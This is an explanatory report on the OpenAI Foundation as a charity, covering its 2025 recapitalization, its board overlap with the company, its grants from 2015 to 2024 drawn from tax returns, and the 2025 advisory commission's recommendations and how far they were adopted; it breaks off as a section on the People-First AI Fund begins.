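# The OpenAI Foundation as a Philanthropic Institution

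## What the OpenAI Foundation is

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and gives money to scientists, community groups and other nonprofits. At the end of 2025 its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It has little experience as a grantmaker. Before 2025 it gave a few million dollars a year, and in August 2026 it still described its team as small while advertising more than 20 jobs.

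OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring the results into use. On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a reorganization called the recapitalization. The nonprofit, until then named OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" from here on). The nonprofit exchanged its old claim on the business for ordinary shares, plus rights to receive more shares later.

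### The mission

The Foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the idea of an AI that can handle nearly any intellectual work a person can, whereas earlier systems did one narrow task. The Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". One could try to check the Charter's definition by going through paid occupations one at a time, but the looser one sets no threshold. The wider field hasn't agreed on a meaning either. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, cites a 1997 definition written with reference to industrial and military operations, and notes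 that usage still varies.

The last four words of the mission, "benefits all of humanity", matter most for grantmaking, and they are very broad. An Alzheimer's laboratory, a job-training charity and a team that tests AI models for dangerous behavior can all claim to serve that goal, so the directors have wide freedom to choose among them.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the recapitalization, faults OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. The mission line in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024, OpenAI's *Form 990*, does not mention safety. But the short mission sentence was already in the 2018 Charter, alongside a separate commitment to do the research "required to make AGI safe".

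### Two bodies, two jobs

The Foundation is one of several shareholders in the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26 percent when the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. On shares alone, the Foundation would be a minority owner.

The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights rather than through its shares. It alone holds these rights, which let it appoint every member of the company's board and replace any of them at any time. The number of shares it holds affects how much money it may one day have to give.

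PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. Its investors can still expect a return. The term causes some confusion because California law also uses "public benefit corporation" for a kind of nonprofit that has no investors.

The Foundation's first job is to govern this business. It chooses the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the Foundation's own board, oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The committee can halt the release of new models, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. The Foundation's second job is to choose charitable causes and to award and pay grants. It describes itself as running its own charitable operations while keeping control of the company.

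This report covers the Foundation's giving and discusses OpenAI's governance only where it affects that giving. One effect comes from the overlap between the people who oversee the Foundation and those who oversee the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. The Foundation calls itself a separate corporation that "operates independently". The two are legally separate, but it is harder to call the Foundation independent in the ordinary sense when most of the people voting on a grant also have duties to a company that the grant might help or embarrass.

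The Foundation and the company are also linked financially. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth, and that the Foundation will use that value to pay for its philanthropy. The Foundation therefore depends on the company's success for funding, rather than on persuading donors.

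As of late 2026, the OpenAI Foundation lists three main programs. The first funds the life sciences and the search for cures. The second, which the Foundation calls AI resilience, covers work to help society withstand the risks of AI, from engineered diseases to unsafe models. The third, civil society and philanthropy, aims to help communities and the organizations that serve them benefit from AI.

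### How a US charity works

A charity in the United States is usually a corporation, but it has no shareholders or other owners, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its assets must go to its charitable purpose, and if it closes, whatever remains must pass to another charitable use. The people who run it, even its founders, cannot sell it and keep the proceeds as a business owner could.

Those people are its directors. They may hire staff to handle daily operations, but the California Attorney General's guidance to charities says directors must keep ultimate authority over everything the corporation does. They also owe it legal duties, chiefly the duty to take reasonable care over decisions and the duty of loyalty, which is to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. On a board like the Foundation's, loyalty is harder to meet, since a director who also helps run the company may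 have to set aside the company's interests when making decisions for the Foundation.

Shareholders can sue or vote out a company's directors who neglect their duties. A charity has no shareholders, so the state does part of this oversight. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the state's attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets, with the power to bring enforcement actions. Delaware's attorney general has a comparable role because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Both officials oversee whether the directors follow the law and use the money for its charitable purpose, but they don't choose the grants.

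The main public source of information about the Foundation is its Form 990, a yearly tax return that shows a charity's assets, grants, pay and related organizations. Charities registered in California must also file it with the state. The return becomes available late, so the Foundation's financial position on December 31, 2025 became widely known only in December 2026, after *The New York Times* obtained the 2025 return.

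US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. According to the IRS, a charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception in the tax code. A private foundation usually gets its money from a single source, such as a family or a business, and mostly makes grants. It must spend about 5 percent of its investment assets each year and obey strict rules against dealings with insiders. A public charity is one that qualifies for an exception, often because it raises money from many sources or runs a hospital or school, and it has no minimum spending requirement.

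The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, though some commentators classed it as a private foundation, a stricter category, after the recapitalization. A reader might reasonably do the same, because it has "foundation" in its name and nearly all its wealth in one company. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how and why it still qualifies as a public charity. The 5 percent rule therefore does not apply to it, and its directors largely decide how much it gives each year.

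### The scale

*OpenAI Foundation* (Νιάκα, 2026), an article on a Greek business site, reports that the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million in available funds. Twelve months later it had $167 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to more. The increase came from the recapitalization rather than from donations. The recapitalization gave the nonprofit's claim on the business a form that accountants could value, at a time when investors were paying very high prices for OpenAI shares.

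That sum puts it ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Gates Foundation had about $86 billion around the time of the recapitalization, roughly half as much. The Lilly Endowment, which grew out of shares in the drug maker Eli Lilly, is also smaller. All such rankings compare estimates of value rather than cash on hand, and shares in a company that is not publicly traded can be hard to sell.

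EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Nearly all of that came in one round in December, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then. The year's grants equaled only about 25 cents for every $1,000 of the Foundation's year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had held its shares in their new form for only two months.

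### Promised, awarded and paid

Reports about charitable giving often confuse pledges, approvals and disbursements. Suppose a foundation announces in January that it will give $10 million to rural libraries. This is a pledge, and no library is yet assured of any of the money. In June the board awards $4 million to a named group of libraries, which is an approval. By December the foundation has sent the group a first installment of $1 million, which is a disbursement. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures, and a reader who saw all three might think one was wrong.

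In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. In March 2026 Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to "invest" at least $1 billion over the following year, including early money toward the $25 billion. Adding the two figures would therefore count some of the money twice. 凤凰网 reported that by December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

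### What people dispute

OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit drew organized opposition well before the nonprofit was giving much away. More than 60 organizations, including nonprofits, civil-rights groups and labor advocates, joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, they worried not only about corporate governance but also about whether assets built up for the public would stay with the public. Now that the Foundation has the assets and has begun to spend, the debate has shifted to its spending.

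People disagree about who oversees the foundation, since most of its directors also help run the company and the attorneys general do not choose grants. They also disagree about whether AI safety should come before causes such as disease research that have other large funders. Critics ask whether the grants serve the company, for instance by bringing in new users or winning over potential opponents. It is also unclear how a charity can give steadily from shares in one private company, whose value rose quickly and could fall just as quickly.

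## The small grants of 2015 to 2024

The nonprofit began as a laboratory funded by donations. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. Over the next three years, donors gave about $97 million and the nonprofit spent about $91 million, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects its tax filings from 2016 to 2024. Much of the spending went to its own researchers, and pay made up about half of the total in 2017.

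One donor promised $20 million in 2017 but did not pay it until 2018. OpenAI's *Schedule O* explains that the gift appears in the audited accounts for 2017 and in the tax return for 2018.

When the for-profit subsidiary opened in 2019, the laboratory moved into it. John Schulman, a senior researcher, for example, earned $216,667 from the nonprofit that year and $250,265 from related organizations, and a year later the nonprofit no longer listed him among its staff. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Donors still gave it $33.6 million in 2019, which paid for most of the grants that followed.

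| Year | Donations received | Grants paid | Total expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $150,000 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $10,250,005 | $12,990,543 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $75,000 | $1,389,564 | $19,885,602 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $363,333 | $1,294,149 | $18,635,938 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $2,641,712 | $2,866,846 | $21,132,340 |
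| 2024 | $4,433 | $7,610,333 | $7,775,308 | $14,048,303 |

From 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit received $7.7 million in donations and gave away $20.9 million. Nearly two-thirds of the donations came in 2023, from sources that OpenAI did not disclose (Firstpost, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made only $76,001 in pay last year*, 2024). In 2024 it received $4,433 in donations.

Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. The nonprofit's net assets weren't all cash and included, for instance, $1.6 million that an affiliate owed it at the end of 2023. The figure also left out the nonprofit's claim on the company, which the accounts did not value before the recapitalization.

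### Basic income and the first grants

Almost half of the grant money in the table went to UBI Charitable, a nonprofit in Oakland, California. UBI stands for universal basic income, the idea of giving everyone regular cash with no conditions. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2020 lists the $10 million grant, which the OpenAI nonprofit itself paid. The form gives the purpose only as "Support" and doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the recipient.

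TechCrunch (2023) traced the money to basic income pilots, and observed that these were meant to fix problems that OpenAI's own technology seemed to be creating. Later returns mention sponsorship of "a comprehensive basic income study" but don't name it. The study is probably the OpenResearch trial, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped start. The trial gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

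The rest of the 2020 grants came to about $250,000, mostly for civil-rights and racial-justice groups such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Equal Justice Initiative. The amounts are not round numbers ($42,945 to the ACLU Foundation, $19,698 to the Equal Justice Initiative), possibly because the nonprofit was matching staff donations, though the return doesn't give a reason. The return also describes OpenAI Scholars, a program of mentoring and support for researchers from underrepresented groups, each of whom completed an open-source project. It doesn't list the program's cost separately, and the nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals that year, so any stipends must have come from another budget.

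Giving nearly stopped in 2021, when the nonprofit granted $75,000. That money probably went to UBI Charitable too, since Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a compilation of tax data, lists that group's total as $10.1 million. Across 2021 and 2022, grants made up about 16 percent of the nonprofit's spending.

### University grants on ethics

The 2022 total of $363,333 consisted of two grants. OpenAI's return for that year lists $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco business, for community engagement on the effects of AI, and $333,333 to Duke University for "Research Support". In 2023 Duke received another $333,333, for "Research AI Morality". Two equal payments of that size look like thirds of a $1 million award, but the 2024 return lists no third payment. The nonprofit may have paid it later, or someone else may have paid it.

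New York University received $395,000 in 2023, the largest grant of the year, for work on ethics and journalism at its Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute. The nonprofit paid for both universities' work, and the tax return does not record competing applicants or results for either.

### Democratic Inputs to AI

The best-documented program of the period began in May 2023, when OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "setting up a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". A chatbot used around the world needs policies on how to answer questions about subjects such as abortion, and at that time a few employees in San Francisco wrote them. OpenAI wanted to know whether ordinary people could help write these policies, and how to combine their answers.

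Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and OpenAI chose ten, which the nonprofit paid. The nonprofit's tax return for 2023 lists seven grants of $100,000 to $110,000 each to US organizations, and about $326,000 in grants to Europe and East Asia. Most of the foreign grants are labeled only "AI Research", but the return describes the nonprofit's foreign grantmaking as part of this program. Together, the US and foreign grants total $1.07 million, about 41 percent of what the nonprofit gave that year.

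Harvard received $110,000. A team that included the Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia developed a way to represent the opinions about AI that people give in their own words, which ordinary voting can't do because it needs a fixed list of options. The team had a language model read each person's answers and predict how far that person would agree with statements they had never seen. The model also drafted new statements meant to satisfy groups of like-minded people. A selection procedure then picked a short list in which any large enough group had a statement of its own. *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, reports that in a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt that a list of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

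The Institute for Meaning Alignment, a small nonprofit in Massachusetts, received $104,000. Its researchers thought that asking people for rules invites them to repeat slogans, so they had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what they would want an AI to pay attention to in a few deliberately divisive cases, such as a request for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map they called a moral graph. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, reports that 89 percent of participants thought the result fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

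These results are encouraging, but they measure only satisfaction. People can feel represented by a short list without agreeing on what a model should do, and neither figure shows how a model would behave after a company trained it on the outcome. Both samples were small, and the second was limited to one country.

OpenAI followed up on the program in January 2024 by announcing a team called Collective Alignment, which would design ways to collect public views and build them into its models. So the program influenced the company's plans. It is much harder to trace any one funded team's method into a released model, and the tax returns don't help because they record payments, not what became of the work.

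The program also raises an awkward question about whom it served, because a charity paid for prototypes that its own company could use. The grantees published their methods, which is a reasonable answer because other developers can use them too. But only the company had a team set up to apply them.

### Programs the company paid for

In June 2023 OpenAI announced a $1 million cybersecurity program to fund the use of AI in defending computer systems against attack. Applicants could ask for support in units of $10,000, as money or as credits for using OpenAI's models. The nonprofit's accounts list Democratic Inputs but not this program. The itemized grants for 2023 and 2024 add up exactly to each year's total, and no item mentions cybersecurity.

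The company therefore most likely paid, at least during those two years. None of the nonprofit's returns show how much of the $1 million the company awarded, or how much of that was cash.

The American Journalism Project, which funds local news, is a similar case. In its 2023 return, the nonprofit names it as a partner in sponsoring research and impact projects but lists no grant to it. In the return's narrative, the nonprofit also claims that "through its control" of the for-profit entities it provided more than $15 million in grants and credits to social benefit and research organizations. The nonprofit's own grants that year came to $2.6 million, so at least $12 million of the claimed support must have come from the company. An unknown part of that was in credits, which cost the company less than their list price and bring in new users.

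### Superalignment grants

In December 2023 OpenAI announced the last and largest program, $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment that July to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship.

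The nonprofit paid for a good part of the Superalignment grants. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 of them, worth $4.93 million. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000 and Harvard $518,000. The smallest grant, $102,000, was one of two to the University of Michigan. All the recipients were universities or research institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for building open language models, which received $250,000.

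That leaves about half of the announced $10 million. Schmidt may have paid some of it directly, and some may have gone out later. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or to foreign organizations in 2024, so if students or researchers abroad received Superalignment money that year, it came from another source not named in the returns.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. The grants funded work outside OpenAI, which did not depend on the team as an internal project would have. The 2024 return shows that the money was paid, but it does not describe any findings or give dates that would show how many payments came after the team was dissolved. The breakup was more likely to hurt OpenAI's use of the research than the research itself, because the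 people who had asked for it and were best placed to use it no longer worked together.

Other safety grants in 2024 included $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received the same amount in 2023, and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, a pooled research fund that OpenAI had started with other AI companies. With the Superalignment grants, these made up 82 percent of the $7.6 million total. The rest supported economic opportunity, farming and education. It included $500,000 for Turnio PBC, a for-profit business working on language models for education and health, and $100,000 to bring Khanmigo, a tutoring program built on OpenAI's models, to school districts.

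### A lapsed charity, or a research charity

Critics have a simple case that the nonprofit stopped being a real charity in 2019. It cut its spending by more than 90%, received almost no donations in most later years, and in 2021 gave away less than the cost of one engineer. By 2024 its only employee was its secretary and treasurer, who received $12,933 from the nonprofit and $166,484 from related organizations. One part-time officer could hardly have reviewed the applications for 14 research grants, so company staff must have done much of the reviewing. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, speaking to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, later asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

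The accounts only partly support this. TechCrunch found that the nonprofit kept all its financial assets in 2019 and put none of its money into the commercial spin-off. In 2024 it gave away 36 percent of what it had at the start of the year, whereas a private foundation must spend about 5 percent. The rate is high only because the accounts assign no value to the nonprofit's claim on the company; with any plausible value included, it would be close to zero.

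The other defense is that the nonprofit's charitable work was its research, so grants were never its main purpose. This is clearly right for 2016 to 2018, when the nonprofit employed the scientists and paid for their research, as a medical research institute would. After 2019, the argument depends on counting the company's work as the nonprofit's, which the nonprofit does at length in its tax returns. The 2020 return lists GPT-3, a language model, among the nonprofit's accomplishments, and the 2024 return lists the video model Sora and free access to a model called o1-mini.

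But the dollar figures beside those descriptions are almost entirely grants, which made up $7.61 million of the $7.67 million in program spending for 2024. Investors and customers were paying for the models. A charity can lawfully pursue its purpose through a business it controls, and some of this work, such as published safety research, benefited outsiders. A commercial product launch is harder to accept as charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Fortune (2026) that the tax forms were poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

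The nonprofit also changed how it described its purpose. The short mission statement in its 2024 tax return replaced one about building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the return on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization.

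## The 2025 commission on the nonprofit's role

On April 2, when the nonprofit was still small, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would build "the best-equipped nonprofit the world has ever seen" and that a temporary commission would advise on the nonprofit's giving. The board had told the company to convene the commission, which would find out what problems nonprofits struggled with most and report back within 90 days.

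At the time, OpenAI was trying to restructure so that the nonprofit would give up control of the business in return for shares. *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment round. It also needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing to stop the plan, and 12 former employees wanted to support him in court. In early April, a group of nonprofits and labor organizations petitioned Bonta to block the plan.

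### The members and their task

OpenAI (2025) named four advisors and a convener on April 15. The best known was Dolores Huerta, then 95, who founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962. Monica Lozano had published *La Opinión*, the country's largest Spanish-language newspaper, and had recently run the College Futures Foundation, which works to get low-income Californians into college. Robert Ross, a physician, had led The California Endowment, a statewide health foundation, for more than two decades. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (Click2Houston, 2025) also describes him as a longtime Republican fundraiser, which OpenAI's biography of him does not mention.

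The convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised California governors of both parties, including Gavin Newsom and Arnold Schwarzenegger. He had also been a senior vice president at The California Endowment, so two of the five had worked at the same foundation.

The company chose all five members on the board's instructions. OpenAI's two announcements and the commission's final report don't mention pay, so it is unclear whether the members were paid, and if so by whom.

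OpenAI asked the commission to advise the board on how to consult the public, to gather ideas from people in health, science, education and public services, and to submit findings within 90 days. The board did not have to follow the commission's advice. Critics wanted Bonta to settle whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company, how much its claim on the business was worth, and who should sit on its board, but OpenAI did not ask the commission to address those questions.

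### Was it political cover?

Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition that became Eyes on OpenAI, called the commission "a calculated distraction" from what he regarded as the misuse of charitable assets for private gain. He told Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, that the commission reminded him of 2008, when banks that had helped cause the financial crash offered to teach everyone else financial literacy.

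An unnamed former OpenAI employee told Lovely that the company's focus on California in its announcements looked like "a bribe" to the state's nonprofits, the groups most likely to oppose the restructuring. Lovely also pointed out that none of the advisors had clear experience in AI governance.

Goldman made a similar argument, noting that OpenAI named the members about a week after the petition to Bonta. OpenAI had announced the commission before that petition, which weakens the argument. But the coalition had been urging Bonta to investigate since January, so OpenAI had reason to worry about California's nonprofits well before April.

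Two scholars at UCLA's law school objected on legal grounds. Rose Chan Loui, who directs its center on nonprofits, thought the commission confirmed that OpenAI wanted "a typical corporate foundation". She told Lovely that such a foundation could do a lot of good, but that the nonprofit's purpose was to see that AGI was developed safely, and its control over a leading AI company was "priceless" for that. Her colleague Michael Dorff commended OpenAI for wanting to use its tools for charity, but didn't think this affected whether the nonprofit could abandon its mission.

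The former employee compared the nonprofit to a hypothetical charity in 1943 that controlled the Manhattan Project and whose mission was to make nuclear technology benefit humanity. The former employee argued that no sum of money would help such a charity pursue its mission as much as keeping that control. On this view, even excellent advice about grants could not make up for the loss of control.

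OpenAI didn't answer Lovely's questions. Three people connected with the commission defended it elsewhere, but none of them addressed the question of control. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an OpenAI director who once ran the Gates Foundation, promised that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the effort would give nonprofits AI tools and save them money on overhead. Zingale told Click2Houston that he wanted to give the power of AI to "everyday people and the community organizations that serve them".

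In May 2025, about three weeks after naming the commission's members, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The most serious form of the complaint, that the commission was cover for ending that control, no longer applied. But OpenAI still needed approval for the rest of the restructuring, and goodwill among California's nonprofits remained useful to it.

### Whom the commission heard

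The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) finished its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, on July 16. Over three months it had invited written comments, held seven community listening sessions and spoken privately with contacts of its members. By its count, more than 500 individuals and 100 organizations took part, which together "represent over 7 million Americans".

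The 7 million figure is the commission's total of the people whom the organizations represent. The commission did not hear from all of these people or survey a sample of them, and it did not publish its calculation. A few large bodies on its list, such as the California Labor Federation and the United Ways of California, could account for much of the total.

The list of participants at the back of the report has about 150 entries, some repeated, and the great majority are in California. They include food banks, farmworker groups, community colleges, churches, unions, arts groups and youth programs in places such as Kern County, Humboldt County and East Palo Alto. Delaware's attorney general also had to review the restructuring, but the only entry clearly from Delaware is a coding school in Wilmington. The commission acknowledged that AI was a global force and said it "began by listening where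 our roots run deepest".

Several participants, including the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers, the College Futures Foundation and The California Endowment, had close ties to the commission's members. This is understandable for a small team with three months to work, but it makes the results a poor guide to what Americans in general want from OpenAI's money.

The commission did hear from opponents, including Aguilar's organization, LatinoProsperity; TechEquity, whose founder, Catherine Bracy, also belonged to the coalition; and Ekō, a campaign group that had urged supporters to write to the commission's members. Ekō's *Tell the OpenAI Commission* suggested talking points, including a request to put board oversight ahead of philanthropy. Only a handful of participants worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI. One was the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano,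 is now a Foundation director.

The members also took steps to show that they were independent of OpenAI. According to their report, they initiated every meeting, and Zingale told Newsday that they chose early on to have no contact with Altman. OpenAI gave them "unfettered access" to its senior researchers, and they left those meetings convinced that the researchers were sincere. They acknowledged that some communities distrusted the process, and called this skepticism a form of accountability.

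### What it recommended

The report makes ten formal recommendations and gives a longer list of causes to fund and changes to how foundations usually work. Much of it is hard to turn into instructions. For instance, the members wanted the nonprofit to become a "civic operating platform" and to move "from charter to covenant". Many proposals are worded with "could" or "may", and none has a budget.

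The commission's members went beyond their remit and argued that AI was "too consequential to be governed solely by the private sector". They wanted a nonprofit to remain in charge, with the attorneys general of California and Delaware continuing to supervise it. They said its directors should put its public mission first, follow strict rules on conflicts of interest and report regularly on their progress. They also wanted to protect the nonprofit from interference by the for-profit business.

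The commission did not ask for separate boards, so OpenAI's directors could accept everything in this part of its report and still sit on both boards, though one commission member had led a foundation with separate governance, the California Endowment. It was one of the foundations created in the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after their charitable assets were safe. These foundations were governed separately from the companies that had funded them. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation later told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI had abandoned that model.

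The commission said the nonprofit should have enough money to run its own programs "in perpetuity", with guaranteed funding from the business and a fair valuation of its assets. It also said the nonprofit should invest its endowment according to its mission, for example in community-owned data systems. The members proposed no minimum payout rate, although the law sets none for public charities, and did not discuss how to turn shares in a private company into cash.

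The commission recommended that the nonprofit adopt a binding "people-first" charter and a written rule that its executive leadership will remain human. Zingale told Newsday that the rule was a serious proposal and "a sign of the times". The commission also said that staff who award grants should serve fixed terms, so that they don't become permanent gatekeepers, and should spend part of their time in community work. It wanted the nonprofit to hire from the communities it serves and to consider offices in rural, tribal and inland areas.

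The commission's members wanted residents to see how their advice had changed a decision, or to learn why it had not. They proposed public dashboards of grants, annual reports in which the nonprofit admits mistakes, and regional hubs through which local institutions would help set funding priorities. They also wrote that dissent should have a formal place in the nonprofit's design. One participant at a listening session in Southern California went further and wanted communities to help decide how the nonprofit distributed its money.

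The commission recommended that the nonprofit quickly set up an emergency fund, designed with local partners, for community organizations that had lost other support. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep money and staff ready for sudden problems such as a disinformation campaign. The members said that slow grant cycles and opaque reviews fail communities in a crisis. They favored long commitments to groups the nonprofit trusted, and did not want applicants to have to copy a funder's language to win support.

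Community organizing, worker training, AI literacy and the arts all appear high on the commission's list of causes to fund first. The commission suggested that the nonprofit could pay an "AI dividend" to residents of a tribal or rural area where automation had displaced workers, or fund parks as places free of AI. Other proposals covered housing, health care and the environmental harms of AI.

The commission mentioned disease research only briefly and gave AI safety little more attention. Safety was seventh among its ten funding priorities, with a call for independent research and for outside groups to test AI systems by trying to make them fail. But the word "safety" does not appear in the ten formal recommendations. Lovely had pointed out in April that the members lacked experience in AI governance, which seems to have affected their advice. They treated AI mainly as a source of inequality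 and distrust, and paid much less attention to the possibility of losing control of it.

### What the Foundation did with the advice

OpenAI's board replied on July 17, thanking the commission's members for "valuable input" and promising to keep listening. It didn't accept or reject any particular recommendation.

By June 2026 the Foundation had hired a chief financial officer, a director of operations and the heads of its main programs, but it was still looking for an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026) reported that the Foundation was also talking to unions, small business owners, civil society groups and economists about AI's effects on jobs.

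The scorecard below compares the main proposals with the public evidence as of December 2026. "Adopted" means the Foundation now does what the commission asked, whether or not the commission was the reason.

| Proposal | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a nonprofit in control of the company | Adopted | The Foundation alone appoints the company's board |
| Give the nonprofit lasting resources | Partly adopted | At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights (EconoTimes), nearly all its wealth, in one private company |
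| Protect it from interference by the business | Partly adopted | Nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards |
| Adopt a binding people-first charter | Not adopted | The OpenAI Foundation's news list from mid-2026 shows no such charter |
| Invest the endowment in community-owned technology | Not adopted | Nearly all the assets were still OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 |
| Require human leadership in writing | Unknown | No public rule has emerged, and the top job was vacant in June 2026 |
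| Limit the terms of grantmaking staff | Unknown | No public evidence either way |
| Give communities a visible influence on decisions | Partly adopted | The Foundation has consulted outside groups, but its own board still makes the decisions |
| Set up a fast emergency fund | Partly adopted | The $50 million People-First AI Fund made its first awards in December 2025, five months after the report |
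| Make long grants with few conditions | Partly adopted | The first round was unrestricted; the length of later support is unclear |
| Keep money ready for sudden problems | Unknown | No public evidence either way |
| Pay for AI literacy | Adopted | The first round included groups working on it |
| Pay for independent safety research | Adopted | The AI resilience program covers model safety |

The commission deserves only limited credit for some of the changes in the table. OpenAI had already decided to keep nonprofit control before the report appeared, and the nonprofit had been paying for outside safety research since 2023. The commission's influence is clearest in the community fund, because it closely matches the emergency fund in the report and the nonprofit had never run anything like it.

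Independence is the most disputed entry. Inside Philanthropy found in June 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors had a vote on the company's board, so Christiano's arrival was a small step toward separation, though critics do not think it is nearly enough. On August 4, 2025, less than three weeks after the report's release, the AI advocacy group Encode (2025) announced an open letter from more than 100 AI experts, former employees and others demanding more openness about the restructuring. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI, arguing that the agreement did not adequately protect the mission or the charitable money (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Two months later Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on the federal securities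 regulator to intervene as well.

OpenAI's treatment of dissent is also hard to reconcile with the report. In its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI looked for ties to him by subpoenaing several nonprofits for internal communications about their organizing and funding. They included the San Francisco Foundation, which had taken part in a listening session. Ross told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing" and attributed them partly to the AI industry's "hyper competitive culture". By then he had no formal way to pursue the matter, because the commission had disbanded after delivering its report and has no role in overseeing the Foundation.

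The Foundation made its largest commitments outside the community fund. Its $25 billion pledge for health and AI resilience was 500 times as large. The gap narrowed slightly when the Foundation later committed an initial $250 million to its work on AI and the economy and planned another $50 million for community groups. The Chronicle credits the commission with recommending the original $50 million fund, but the members had asked only for a "substantial" commitment, and their report contains no dollar figures.

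## The People-First AI Fund

In July 2025, the day after the commission's report came out, OpenAI promised an initial $50 million to nonprofits and community organizations. OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* presented the money as a response to the commission's call for quick, direct help, and mentioned education, economic opportunity, community organizing and health care as likely uses.

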